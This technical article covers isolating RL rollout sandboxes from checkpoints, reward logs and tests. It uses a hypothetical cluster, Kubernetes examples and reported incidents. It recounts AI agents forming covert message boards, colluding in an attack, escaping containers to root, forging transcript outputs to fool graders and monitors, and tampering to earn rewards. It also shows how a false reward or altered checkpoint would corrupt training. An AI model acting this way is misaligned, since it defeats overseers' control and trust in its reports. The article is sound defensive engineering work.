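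Reading the weights loads them into the container's memory, but they are still inside the cluster. Copying them from `ckpt` to `scratch` also leaves them on the same file server. To steal the model, the code also needs a route to an outside machine, such as an internet connection, a package service that forwards requests, or a results directory that another program uploads. Trajectories are a poor route because each one holds little data. Liu and colleagues limit each trajectory to 131,072 tokens, so even at four bytes per token, 2 terabytes would need about 3.8 million trajectories.

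Network limits can fail. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in July, but they reached the internet by exploiting the package repository, and one of them used it to download a private 731-megabyte file. A service meant for installing software can therefore carry a substantial file, although this one was downloaded into the environment rather than sent out of it, and a 2-terabyte checkpoint is about 2,700 times as large.

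OpenAI has since restricted outbound connections to approved destinations and added checks for unusually large transfers. It also moved the checkpoints of the models that drove the attack to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations.

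## What write access lets code change

On the hypothetical cluster, a rollout container can write to every file it can read. A changed file affects the model only when the trainer, the rollout controller, the grader or the inference server next reads it, so the harm depends on which component reads the file and when. As of October 2026, no public report describes a rollout changing a reward log, training dataset or checkpoint through a storage mount. The effects of such a change can be inferred from how training works, and the evidence that agents might attempt one comes from other systems they could write to.

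### Training systems that exchange files

prime-rl, an open-source framework from the company Prime Intellect, splits a run between an inference server, a trainer and an orchestrator, which runs the rollouts and prepares the training batches. According to Prime Intellect's *prime rl*, these processes normally exchange data directly. ZMQ, a messaging library, carries rollouts to the trainer, and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, carries new weights to the inference server.

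Both exchanges can also use files. A team can choose files for the rollouts to keep them on disk, and the framework switches to files for the weights when the trainer updates only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Files used to be the default for both, as an older page, Prime Intellect's *Overview*, shows. With files for both, a training step goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator runs a group of rollouts against the inference server and collects their rewards.
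2. It computes the advantages, packs the rollouts into a batch and writes the batch to disk.
3. The trainer reads the batch and computes new weights.
4. The trainer offers the new version by placing a marker file in a directory such as `broadcasts/step_40`, then waits until the receiving process adds a marker of its own.
5. The trainer writes the weights, with one marker for the start and another for the end, and the receiver loads them from disk.

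Prime Intellect's *Training* describes the four markers for a related case, where a separate process evaluates a model during supervised fine-tuning. It also covers checkpoints, which the trainer saves in another directory of the same run. The inference server saves nothing and gets its weights from the latest checkpoint after a restart.

In this sequence, the orchestrator computes the advantages before the trainer receives the batch. If someone later changes a score in the run's metrics file, the dashboard graphs change but the weights don't. Changing the batch file before the trainer reads it does affect the weights. On the hypothetical cluster, the trainer computes advantages from the reward log, so a harmful change to the log can affect the weights if it is made before the trainer reads the log.

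Code with write access could also disrupt training through the marker files, although they hold no training data. Deleting the receiver's marker could leave the trainer waiting, and writing a false end marker could make the receiver load incomplete weights. WebGym also keeps control information in shared storage. Its main machine writes its network address there so that the other machines can find it.

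Several other systems pass weights through files. PyTorch's *vllm double buffer* describes a trainer that writes weights to a shared directory, then signals the workers of vLLM, a widely used inference program, to load them. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open-source libraries, lists filesystem checkpoints among the usual methods, alongside NCCL and HTTP. The main drawback is speed. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes loading from disk as simple but gives a time of several minutes for a model of about one terabyte. Prime Intellect calls filesystem transfer a common solution between data centres, where NCCL is less suitable.

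Model-written code can change the files in these directories only if a rollout container mounts them as well.

### One false reward in a group of eight

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the date task and only one repairs the program. Before the trainer reads the log, a process changes the score of one failed attempt from 0 to 1. The mean reward rises from 0.125 to 0.25, and the standard deviation rises from about 0.331 to √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

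| Attempt | Reward before | Advantage before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real success | 1 | 2.65 | 1 | 1.73 |
| The failure with the changed score | 0 | −0.38 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Each of the other six failures | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |

One edit changes all eight advantages. The trainer now reinforces a broken repair as strongly as the correct one, whose advantage has fallen by about a third. The penalty for each of the other six failures grows by about half, although those attempts did not change.

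The damage is worse when none of the eight attempts solves the task. Equal rewards would have taught the model nothing, but one false score gives the changed attempt an advantage of 2.65, and everything the model learns from the group is wrong. Changing all eight scores to 1 would prevent the model from learning from any attempt that really succeeded.

A rollout's ordinary commands can't change its own score, because the grader writes the score after the attempt ends. They could change the scores of faster attempts in the same group, which stay in the log until the slowest attempt finishes. If one of the six remaining failures had made the edit in the table, its advantage would have dropped from −0.38 to −0.58, so training would have slightly discouraged the behaviour. Training would reinforce it only if the rollout that made the edit also got the higher reward, for example by leaving a process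 running in the container to change its score after grading.

Code can also earn a false reward by changing what the grader inspects, without touching the log. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a specified update time. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access, and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward. OpenAI found that probing of infrastructure outside the task increased during one of the training runs behind the model that later drove the attack on Hugging Face.

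Correcting a false score in the reward log after the update does not correct the weights. The team would have to go back to a checkpoint saved before that update and retrain from there.

### Changed trajectories and datasets

The trainer reinforces the text in a trajectory by an amount that depends on the reward. If someone replaces the text of a successful trajectory and leaves its reward of 1, training may make the model more likely to produce text it never generated. The hypothetical cluster keeps both the reward and trajectory files in `rewards`, so the same mount gives write access to both.

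A changed task can affect many updates, while a false reward affects only one. Suppose three of eight attempts at the date task return the correct date. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.29, and each failure has about −0.77. If someone changes the expected date in the hidden test to a wrong one that two of the failed attempts returned, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the three correct attempts get −0.58, so the trainer pushes the model away from the right answer.

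An altered test distorts the scoring every time its task comes up. In a run that repeats its tasks as often as the Arctic-SWE experiment did, one altered test would distort more than 200 groups. The reward log would look normal because the grader would have scored every attempt correctly against the altered test.

If the program that hands out tasks reads the whole dataset into memory at the start, a later change to the dataset has no effect until the run restarts. The change then takes effect alongside anything else the team altered for the restart, which makes its effects harder to trace. A change to the validation data may lead the team to keep a worse checkpoint, even though the model isn't trained on that data.

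### Changed checkpoints

The trainer holds the current weights in GPU memory and normally reads a checkpoint only when it restarts. But on the hypothetical cluster, the inference server loads each new checkpoint as soon as the trainer saves it, so a changed checkpoint would affect the next batch of rollouts.

If only the inference server loads the changed weights, the damage is limited, because the trainer still has the correct weights and its next save replaces the changed ones on the server. Until then, the trainer learns from rollouts that the changed model generated. prime-rl reports how much the model that generated the rollouts differs from the trainer's current model, so a large change would probably raise that figure. It also discards old rollouts, by default those more than eight weight versions behind, but this wouldn't remove recent rollouts from the changed model.

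If the trainer restarts from the changed checkpoint, every later checkpoint inherits the change. Suppose a prime-rl run saves every 25 steps, keeps the last three checkpoints and resumes from a changed file at step 500. By step 575, the three checkpoints are from steps 525, 550 and 575, and all descend from the changed one. Prime Intellect documents an option that also permanently keeps the checkpoint from every hundredth step. With it, the team could return to step 400, unless someone had changed that file too.

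Random damage to a checkpoint would often make loading fail or the model produce nonsense, so engineers would soon notice. An older checkpoint copied over a newer one would be harder to spot, because it loads normally and the model still works, only less well. Changing the saved optimizer state alters the size and direction of the next updates, and changing the saved data position can make the run repeat or skip tasks. The run configuration, which the hypothetical cluster also keeps in `ckpt`, is a short text file that ordinary commands can edit. Some checkpoint formats can also execute code in the process that loads them.

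People with access to a cluster may also interfere with training on purpose. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said online claims about the scale of the damage were seriously exaggerated, and it did not explain how the intern had interfered. The case is a reason to treat insiders as a possible threat, but it does not show that anyone altered a checkpoint.

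### How a writable area becomes a communication channel

Rollouts can exchange messages through any storage where one can leave something that another can see. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI and involves a package repository, a network service from which agents installed software, rather than a filesystem mount. Agents in separate containers used the same repository, and each could see traces of what the others did there, as they could in a shared directory.

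The messages began during training on May 12, 2026, when an agent that needed a missing database file left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same credential for the repository, so they could do this without exploiting a vulnerability.

After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. On July 8, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found another way to communicate, by putting messages in directory names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied this second message board for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that creating the directories took only the minimal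 permissions needed to install packages.

By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents split larger files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and stored each as a separate entry. They also set up mailboxes and assigned work to each other. Near the end, they signed some messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

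Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The board let agents share risks that an agent working alone would have had little reason to take. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks, or gave them up, to test an idea for the others.

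On the hypothetical cluster, `scratch` could serve the same purpose. File permissions that stop one rollout from reading another's files may still let it list their names, and at OpenAI the names were enough to pass messages. A channel needs both a writer and a reader, so a directory of inputs that every rollout mounts read-only can't serve as one. A cache that rollouts only download from still can, if it records the names they request and other rollouts can see the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had used the repository's cache in this way too.

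Training can make such behaviour more common. OpenAI reviewed earlier runs and found rare cases in which agents left notes in shared infrastructure, often as memory for themselves or to test a system. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they could cooperate. OpenAI believes the behaviour began with training on an official teamwork tool, and says further training reinforced it. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

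### False entries in transcripts

The agents in the July evaluation believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a correct answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check, but the belief led many agents to look for ways to change the record.

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts. At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false entries. In these, the agent had interfered with the system that runs commands, so the transcript recorded output that the listed command hadn't produced. The most advanced methods let an agent run a different command from the one in the transcript.

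All the false entries the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests. The true share may be higher, because their automated search missed several cases they found in other ways. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the incident.

Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries. Some edited or deleted log files inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, which a separate mechanism had recorded. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in the real transcript, but they could not rule it out.

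OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contain false outputs, which seems to conflict with that report. Wijk and colleagues guess that a model checking the agents' methods would have read transcripts like theirs. If OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts, its statement is wrong as ordinarily understood.

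OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, since its report does not identify them. It may also mean that nobody altered the logs after the system wrote them. That would fit the investigators' findings, because the outputs were already false when the logging system received them, so the log accurately recorded what the agent got back but not what had run. Neither report settles the question. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

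The first lesson for a training cluster is to keep the authoritative log where the container can't write to it. In the hypothetical cluster, the controller instead stores trajectories in `rewards`, which every rollout container mounts read-write, so a rollout could change another attempt's earlier entries with an ordinary text editor. The agents at OpenAI tried hard to change earlier entries in their own transcripts and apparently never succeeded.

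Moving the log to another machine doesn't help if model-written code can alter the information before it is logged. In the most serious cases at OpenAI, agents had broken out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine and replaced part of the system that executed their commands. A log on another machine would have stored the same false outputs. The team also needs a record of executed commands made outside that virtual machine, and a grader that checks the result directly instead of relying on the output in the transcript.

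DeepSeek had to defend a similar component, the program whose logs its agents had searched for answers. Huang and colleagues report that agents also tried to forge requests to this program and overwrite the shell it used, sometimes to insert commands into later sessions. DeepSeek's access restrictions therefore also cover the program's communication channels and apply even to processes that run as root in the sandbox.

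The log should also survive the container. Wijk and colleagues estimate that container resets erased 3 to 4 percent of the activity of agents that had found the message board. Agents could also have changed or deleted messages on the board before OpenAI made the investigators' copy on July 20, because they had held administrator access to the repository. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents changed much.

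### Accidental damage

Ordinary mistakes can also damage shared storage. One of DeepSeek's agents ran a command that prints text endlessly, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output so that users could retrieve it later. If one in a hundred of 4,096 rollouts made the same mistake and each produced 30 gigabytes, a single training step would add about 1.2 terabytes. On the hypothetical cluster, this output would share a filesystem with the checkpoints, and if the filesystem filled up, the trainer could no longer save its progress.

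A limit on how much output the platform keeps would have prevented the DeepSeek case, but a read-only mount would not have, because the platform wrote the output on the agent's behalf. The number of files can also cause problems. The part of OpenAI's repository that contained the message board had about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it, and one agent introduced mailboxes because the main list had become too long to use. Earlier, in the early July outage, heavy use by agents had made the repository unavailable.

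In another case at DeepSeek, an agent searched for text in every file it could reach, starting from the root directory. The search read a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. With `/shared/run42` mounted, the same search would also try to read every checkpoint through the file server, slowing the server for the whole cluster. A clean-up command that started in the wrong directory could do more damage by deleting the reward log or the only recent checkpoint.

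## Separate storage and read-only mounts for rollouts

The engineers of the hypothetical cluster can already limit a rollout to one task's folder and one `scratch` folder. But that limit works only if every pod is configured correctly, because the same file server still holds the checkpoints, the reward log and the hidden tests. A safer design keeps these files on storage that neither the rollout containers nor their machines can reach, so a mistake in one pod's configuration exposes much less.

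### Separate filesystems or buckets

The engineers first split `/shared/run42` into five stores, each a separate filesystem or bucket. Exporting five directories from one NFS filesystem would isolate the data less, because a client may be able to reach files outside the directory it mounted.

| Store | Contents | Who writes | Who reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `train` | Checkpoints, optimizer state, run configuration | Trainer, engineers | Trainer, inference server |
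| `records` | Reward log, trajectories | Rollout controller, grader | Trainer |
| `tests` | Hidden tests, reference answers | People who prepare tasks | Grader |
| `tasks` | Prompts, input files | People who prepare tasks | Rollout controller, storage broker |
| `results` | Rollout outputs that passed the broker's checks | Storage broker | Grader |

The rollout container cannot access any of these stores. It works on its own temporary disk. A trusted service called a storage broker copies the task's inputs to that disk and collects the output.

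Kubernetes namespaces are no substitute for separate stores. Suppose the engineers create one namespace for training and another for rollouts, and give each a claim to its own PersistentVolume:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: PersistentVolume
metadata:
  name: training-files
spec:
  capacity: { storage: 50Ti }
  accessModes: [ReadWriteMany]
  nfs: { server: files.example, path: /shared/run42 }
---
apiVersion: v1
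kind: PersistentVolume
metadata:
  name: rollout-files
spec:
  capacity: { storage: 1Ti }
  accessModes: [ReadWriteMany]
  nfs: { server: files.example, path: /shared/run42 }
```

Kubernetes treats these as two volumes because they have different names, and it doesn't compare their servers and paths. The namespace controls who may create or use objects such as pods and claims, but file operations go from the node to the file server without passing through the Kubernetes API. A file that the trainer writes through `training-files` therefore appears at once in `rollout-files`. If one volume's path lies inside the other's, the two volumes share only the files under the inner path.

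An NFS volume's stated capacity gives no protection either. Kubernetes uses it only to match claims to volumes, so a rollout could fill the whole filesystem. Some provisioners, the programs that create volumes on request, make each new volume a folder in one shared export. The pods then mount different folders, but a node that can mount the export may be able to reach all of them. To find out whether two volumes are separate, the engineers have to check the storage behind them.

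### Separate identities and machines

Each component also needs its own storage identity. The trainer's identity can write to `train` but can't open `tests`, and the grader's can read `tests` but can't open `train`. The grader's limits matter because it starts containers that run model-written code, so a flaw in the grader is more likely to be attacked than a flaw in the inference server. The rollout container has no storage identity, so it holds no credentials that code could find.

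Rollouts should also run on nodes that mount no training storage and have no network route to the storage servers. The `nodeSelector` setting in the earlier pod specification sends rollouts to these nodes but doesn't keep other pods away. To keep other pods away, administrators add a taint to each node, which makes Kubernetes avoid placing a pod there unless the pod's specification tolerates the taint.

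On July 19, 2026, agents at OpenAI used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from a container running the package repository to root on its node, and then moved to connected systems. Agents also gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster that day. A taint would not stop a cluster administrator, who can create a pod on any node and attach any volume that the node can reach. A separate Kubernetes cluster for rollouts therefore gives better protection than a group of nodes in the training cluster, provided the rollout cluster holds no credentials for the training cluster.

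Agent Sandbox, an open-source project that manages sandboxes on Kubernetes, includes a small example of this division. A trusted process runs in Ray, a framework for distributed Python programs, and sends each command to a gVisor container. The example isolates the container from Ray's control services and shared data store, and the pod template lists no volumes.

### Private scratch space and the storage broker

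On Kubernetes, the rollout's temporary disk can be an `emptyDir` volume:

```yaml
volumes:
  - name: work
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 20Gi
```

Kubernetes creates an empty directory on the node when the pod starts and deletes it when the pod is removed. If the directory grows beyond 20 gigabytes, Kubernetes evicts the pod. Kubernetes checks the size only periodically, so a program that writes quickly can exceed the limit before the next check, but the extra data goes to the node's disk, not the filesystem that holds the checkpoints.

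Each rollout should get a new directory, because cleaning an old one is harder than it looks. Yan and colleagues, whose system can reuse grading containers, found that the usual commands for resetting a code repository don't restore the rest of the environment. Their program records the original state of the repository, installed packages, system directories and running processes, and compares it with the state after each use. On one set of tasks, 8 of 64,199 checks found that the container had to be replaced. On another set, where the tests often left rebuilt files behind, 23.7 percent did.

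The broker needs no mount in the container. Sandbox platforms already run a small program in each container to receive commands, and the programs that DeepSeek and Yan et al. use can also read and write files. When the rollout controller starts an attempt at the date task, the broker can send the files of `task-0917` through this program.

Collecting the output takes more care. Suppose the broker reads the rollout's disk from the node:

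1. The controller stops every process in the container, so no process can change a file between the check and the copy.
2. The broker opens only the agreed output file, `/work/result.patch`, and refuses to follow symbolic links anywhere in the path.
3. It confirms that it has opened a regular file with only one name, because a second name would be a hard link.
4. It copies the contents and counts the bytes as it reads them. If the count passes a limit, say 10 megabytes, it stops and rejects the file.
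5. It saves the copy in `results` under a name of its own choice, such as `88213.patch`, and never replaces an existing file.

The broker must check links because it can open files that the rollout can't. A symbolic link to a reference answer is useless inside the container, but if the broker followed it on a machine with access to `tests`, it would copy the answer into `results`. Running the broker without access to `tests` or `train` protects those stores even if the check fails. A private disk also makes hard links harmless, since a hard link can't refer to a file on another filesystem.

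The file's type matters for a similar reason. A named pipe looks like a file, but a program that reads from it may wait forever for data. An archive can expand to many times its size and can contain links and paths that lead outside the directory where the broker unpacks it. A single text file avoids these problems, so the engineers should ask for one wherever the task allows.

Yan and colleagues use a closely similar design in production. When the model stops, the trainer extracts a patch, a text description of the changes to the task's code. It leaves out changes to test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used such a file to bypass the tests. A separate container, started from the original image, then receives only the patch and the official tests, so other files the model left behind never reach the grader. In a 20-step trial, the system successfully applied and graded all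 640 patches.

The filter may rarely be needed. Yan and colleagues searched 211,625 earlier trajectories for patches that touched test-configuration files. Among the attempts that had earned a reward and entered training, they found ten with such patches, and none of those patches had changed the test results. But the search left out most runs of the two largest campaigns, and a lack of successful cheating in old runs is little evidence of how later models will behave. Leaving these files out of patches has almost no downside, so the low count is a weak reason not to filter them.

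These checks can't make the output safe to run. A small, well-formed patch still contains model-written code, so the grader has to run it in another rollout container. The broker is also software that handles untrusted files, and every rollout can reach it. OpenAI's package repository was exposed in the same way, and agents exploited it to reach the internet. A broker should therefore do very little. The engineers could run one small program that reads `tasks` and another that writes `results`, so that a flaw in either gives access to only one store.

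### What a read-only mount prevents

Teams usually mount inputs that are too large to copy for every rollout as read-only. How well this protects the inputs depends on which machine enforces the read-only setting.

In the corrected pod specification for the hypothetical cluster, `readOnly: true` appears twice for the task's folder. Under `volumeMounts`, it makes the node's kernel reject writes from that container. Other containers can still write through their own mounts, and a process with the privilege to change mounts may be able to remove the restriction. Under `volumes`, it makes the node mount the NFS directory read-only, which limits every container that uses this mount. Root on the node can still mount the directory again with write access. Only a rule on the storage side, such as a read-only export or a bucket policy without write permission, can stop root on the node from writing,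 and only if the node can't use an identity with more access. For rollouts, the engineers should set all three restrictions.

Nested mounts are a common gap. Suppose a node has a dataset at `/srv/data` and a separate disk for a cache at `/srv/data/cache`. If a pod mounts `/srv/data` with `readOnly: true`, Kubernetes by default applies the setting only to the top mount. The container can't change the dataset, but it may be able to write to the cache. Another option closes the gap:

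```yaml
volumeMounts:
  - name: data
    mountPath: /data
    readOnly: true
    recursiveReadOnly: Enabled
```

This option became stable in Kubernetes 1.33. It needs Linux 5.12 or later and a container runtime that supports it. If the node can't apply the setting, a pod that uses `Enabled` fails to start. With `IfPossible`, the pod starts anyway and its nested mounts stay writable, so this value suits compatibility better than security. Recent versions of Docker make nested mounts read-only by default where the kernel allows it.

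Even a recursive read-only mount permits some writes, because the kernel's check covers only regular files, directories and symbolic links. A process can still write to a named pipe or connect to a Unix socket (a file through which programs on one machine exchange data), because the data goes to another program and not to the disk. The container runtime's socket is therefore dangerous even on a read-only mount.

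A read-only mount also doesn't keep files secret, so a rollout with all of `/shared/run42` mounted read-only could still copy the reference answers. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a training system from Huawei that mounts the agent's software and the grading tools read-only in each sandbox. That works for tools that contain no answers. The system hides the project's version history while the agent works and restores it for grading if the tests need it. Reference answers also need to be hidden while the agent works or, preferably, kept in a separate grading container.

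Finally, giving rollouts read-only access doesn't stop anyone else from changing the data. If someone corrects an error in `dates.csv` while eight attempts at the date task are running, the faster attempts may read the old file and the slower ones the new file. The trainer would then be comparing rewards from two different tasks as if they were the same task. If an intruder with write access changes the file, every rollout reads the change through its read-only mount.

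### Immutable snapshots

A snapshot preserves files as they were at one moment. A file server can create one, or engineers can pack a folder into a read-only image file.

| Method | Can the rollout change the source? | Can another writer change what the rollout reads? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mount of a live folder | No | Yes | Very little |
| File server snapshot | No | No, although an administrator can delete it | Space for old data |
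| Read-only image file | No | Only by replacing the image file | A new image for each version |
| Private copy on the rollout's disk | No | No | Copying time and disk space |

The date-task attempts would all read the same `dates.csv` from a snapshot, and later groups would read the corrected version from a new snapshot. This makes results easier to reproduce, because the controller can record which snapshot each rollout used.

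Snapshots can make it harder to keep reference answers hidden from rollouts. If someone leaves an answer in a task's folder and later deletes it, the older snapshots still contain it. Some file servers show their snapshots to clients in a hidden directory, often called `.snapshot` or `.zfs`, where a rollout could find the deleted file. Administrators can usually hide these directories or turn off access to them.

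In July, agents got OpenAI's package repository to store one of their own container images under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it, but a machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' image instead. In their training campaigns, Yan and colleagues requested images by digest, a short value computed from an image's contents that changes if the contents change. A machine that checks the digest rejects a substituted image.

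### How DeepSeek separates its sandboxes

DeepSeek's platform uses much of this design at large scale. Huang and colleagues report that one unit of about 160 machines serves around 3 million sandboxes a day.

The training code runs on trusted GPU servers, and the sandboxes run on other machines. DeepSeek isolates the two networks except for one path, a service called the API server. The training code sends it every request, including those to create a sandbox, run a command or return output, and the service forwards each one to the machine that holds the sandbox. Another service first checks whether the caller may create or delete sandboxes. Ordinary containers run inside virtual machines, so code that escapes a container must also escape the virtual machine to reach the physical one. However, many containers can share one virtual machine, and it doesn't protect them from each other.

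A sandbox's files come in layers: a base image with the operating system, a workspace with the task's code, and toolkits such as the agent's own software. DeepSeek stores these layers on 3FS, its distributed filesystem, in a read-only format called EROFS. For containers, each machine keeps the file names and other metadata on its local disk and fetches the contents from 3FS when a program reads them.

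Overlayfs, a Linux filesystem that merges several directory trees into one, stacks the read-only layers and puts a writable directory from the machine's local disk on top. When a rollout edits `dates.py`, overlayfs copies the file to the writable directory and changes it there. The layer on 3FS and the file in every other sandbox stay the same. DeepSeek chose local writes for speed, because 3FS handles small random writes poorly, but they also keep the rollout's ordinary writes off shared storage.

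Agents that build tasks work in the same kind of sandbox, under separate accounts. When an environment is ready, the platform saves the changes in its writable directory as a snapshot for starting new sandboxes. Anything that DeepSeek's clean-up misses would therefore be in every later rollout of the task.

Inside each sandbox, DeepSeek uses AppArmor, a Linux security feature that restricts programs by policy, to control which files and sockets the agent's processes may use. The rules apply even to root in the container, because the kernel checks them separately from file modes. Other kernel filters limit each sandbox's network traffic to the services its task needs, and the training framework can change the list of allowed services between stages of a task. An agent damaged a filesystem while trying to get round the file controls. Huang and colleagues describe the controls as a partial defence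 that does not prevent, for example, crashes from kernel bugs.

The account is least complete on storage. Huang and colleagues say they reuse 3FS because it already supports DeepSeek's production training. They do not describe how DeepSeek separates the image layers from the training files, or which parts of 3FS code could open if it took control of a sandbox machine. The machines may have very narrow access, but the paper gives no evidence either way.

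DeepSeek's cloud machines come closer to fully separate storage. At busy times, the platform runs some containers on rented virtual machines, which mount a cloud filesystem with a 30-terabyte copy of the most useful image data. That copy covers the image files that 70 percent of container tasks read. DeepSeek set this up to gain capacity, but the setup shows that a large platform can start many of its rollouts from a filesystem that holds only images.

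Since DeepSeek-V4.1, a worker container and the agent's sandbox have held the full state of the rollout outside the GPU servers. DeepSeek often interrupts GPU jobs, which used to stop the program that ran the rollout as well. An interrupted job can now reconnect and continue, but protecting that state now depends on keeping the agent out of the worker container.

In one of the paper's tests, DeepSeek started 8,192 containers on ten machines. All tasks finished in about 35 minutes when layers loaded on demand, as fast as when every image was already on the machines, compared with more than 60 minutes with full image downloads. On-demand loading also reduced disk writes on each machine from more than 1,600 gigabytes to about 700. In another test, mounting read-only layers instead of unpacking an archive in every sandbox cut the time from 79 minutes to 45.

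These figures show that read-only layers on shared storage can be as fast as local copies. They don't measure security, because the evaluation left out the access controls. The comparison was also with full downloads and archives, so it doesn't show what a team would lose by giving up a shared writable mount.

### OpenAI's changes after July

On July 20, OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every workload in the container service its agents had used. Its new rules require high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. The sandbox and the cluster have independent network controls, so a failure of one set should not give the code outside access. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services these sandboxes can still reach.

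OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage to lock down the models. It has also begun rekeying the checkpoints, which presumably means replacing the keys that protect them. OpenAI does not report that a rollout had reached these checkpoints, so the move is not evidence that one did.

The clean-up also shows that storing checkpoints in one place is useful because a team then has fewer places to search. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads with these models were shut down and the weights locked, but on July 29 OpenAI shut down another checkpoint of the same family that it had only then identified.

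### Cost, debugging and tools that write to their own folders

Read-only mounts break some tools. DeepSeek considered mounting workspaces and toolkits as read-only directories, but found that a mount hides whatever the image already has at that path, and that some tools write to the directory where they are installed. Python, for example, saves compiled code in `__pycache__` folders beside the source files. Overlayfs solves both problems because it merges the directories and sends writes to the sandbox's own disk. If only a few tools write to their install directories, a team can redirect those writes instead. Python's `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX` setting does this for compiled code, and Du and colleagues send temporary files from package installation to a directory in memory.

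Debugging becomes less convenient because an engineer can no longer open a failed rollout's folder from any machine, and the folder disappears with the container. To help with this, the broker can collect a size-limited log along with the output, and the platform can keep a disk snapshot for a sample of failures. An engineer should open these snapshots in another sandbox, since they contain files written by the model.

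More seriously, stricter isolation can change rewards without causing an obvious error. Yan and colleagues tested the known correct patches for 500 tasks under different conditions, and the verdict on 15 of them depended on the conditions. For 11 of those, it depended on whether the container could send traffic out. A missing mount could also change rewards, as a failed download did in the Verl-SWE-RL run, where it made every reward zero. Before training, Yan and colleagues check that each task's correct patch passes and an empty patch fails. A team should repeat this check after changing the mounts. It takes 0.06 to 0.14 hours of container time per task, or 120 to 280 hours for 2,000 tasks.

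The time spent copying depends on the size of the inputs. If each of 4,096 rollouts needs 50 megabytes, a training step copies about 205 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds at a total bandwidth of 100 gigabits per second. At one gigabyte each, copying takes about five and a half minutes, which makes read-only layers or a copy shared by a task's rollouts more attractive. Yan and colleagues decided against on-demand loading because it needs another component on every node.

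Separate machines add little to the total cost, because most of the budget goes to GPUs. Yan and colleagues estimate that all sandbox resources in three of their training campaigns cost 1.7 to 4.0 percent as much as the GPUs. Doubling those resources would add at most about 4 percent of the GPU cost. However, a fixed group of machines can run out of capacity while others sit idle. In one case, a rule confined workers to 115 nodes that were already full, although the cluster had room elsewhere.

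Virtual machines cost more. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one node, but its figure for microVMs is 800. The two kinds of sandbox run different tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much stronger isolation costs. A small team that can't afford microVMs or separate nodes can still move its checkpoints, reward log and hidden tests to a filesystem or bucket that no rollout mounts. To reach them, code in a rollout would then have to escape its container or find a credential or network route that the team had overlooked.

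## Loading checkpoints with digests and signatures

Someone could still change a checkpoint on separate storage through a sandbox escape, an overlooked credential or insider access. The trainer and the inference server should therefore check each checkpoint before loading it. A changed file can run code in the program that loads it, or load normally with altered weights. Safe file formats prevent the code from running, and digests and signatures detect the altered weights.

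### Checkpoint files that run code

Python's pickle format stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can tell the loader to call a named Python function. This lets pickle save objects of almost any class, but it also lets whoever writes the file choose what code runs. If someone replaces `step_400.pt` with a harmful pickle, its code runs with the trainer's user ID and storage credentials when the trainer loads the file. That code could read the reward log and replace every later checkpoint.

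The `weights_only=True` setting in PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, limits a pickle to tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold weights), simple containers and a short list of approved functions. PyTorch's documentation treated this setting as safe, but Ji'an Zhou found that a file could run code despite it, according to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and is fixed in version 2.6.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in an open vulnerability database.

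Version 2.6 also made `weights_only=True` the default. A team that stays on an older version during a long run to avoid changing its results has neither the fix nor the safer default.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions and so cannot call functions. A file starts with a header in JSON, a plain-text data format, that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The raw numbers follow. The loader checks that the positions make sense and copies the numbers into memory. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous.

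Safetensors stores only tensors and short text notes, but a checkpoint for resuming a run contains more than that. PyTorch's own format for large runs, Distributed Checkpoint, writes a directory of data files and a `.metadata` file that records where each piece of each tensor is, so a run can resume on a different number of GPUs. In PyTorch's 2025 releases, the standard reader loads `.metadata` as an ordinary pickle, so a team that sets `weights_only=True` in its own code may still load an unrestricted pickle through this reader.

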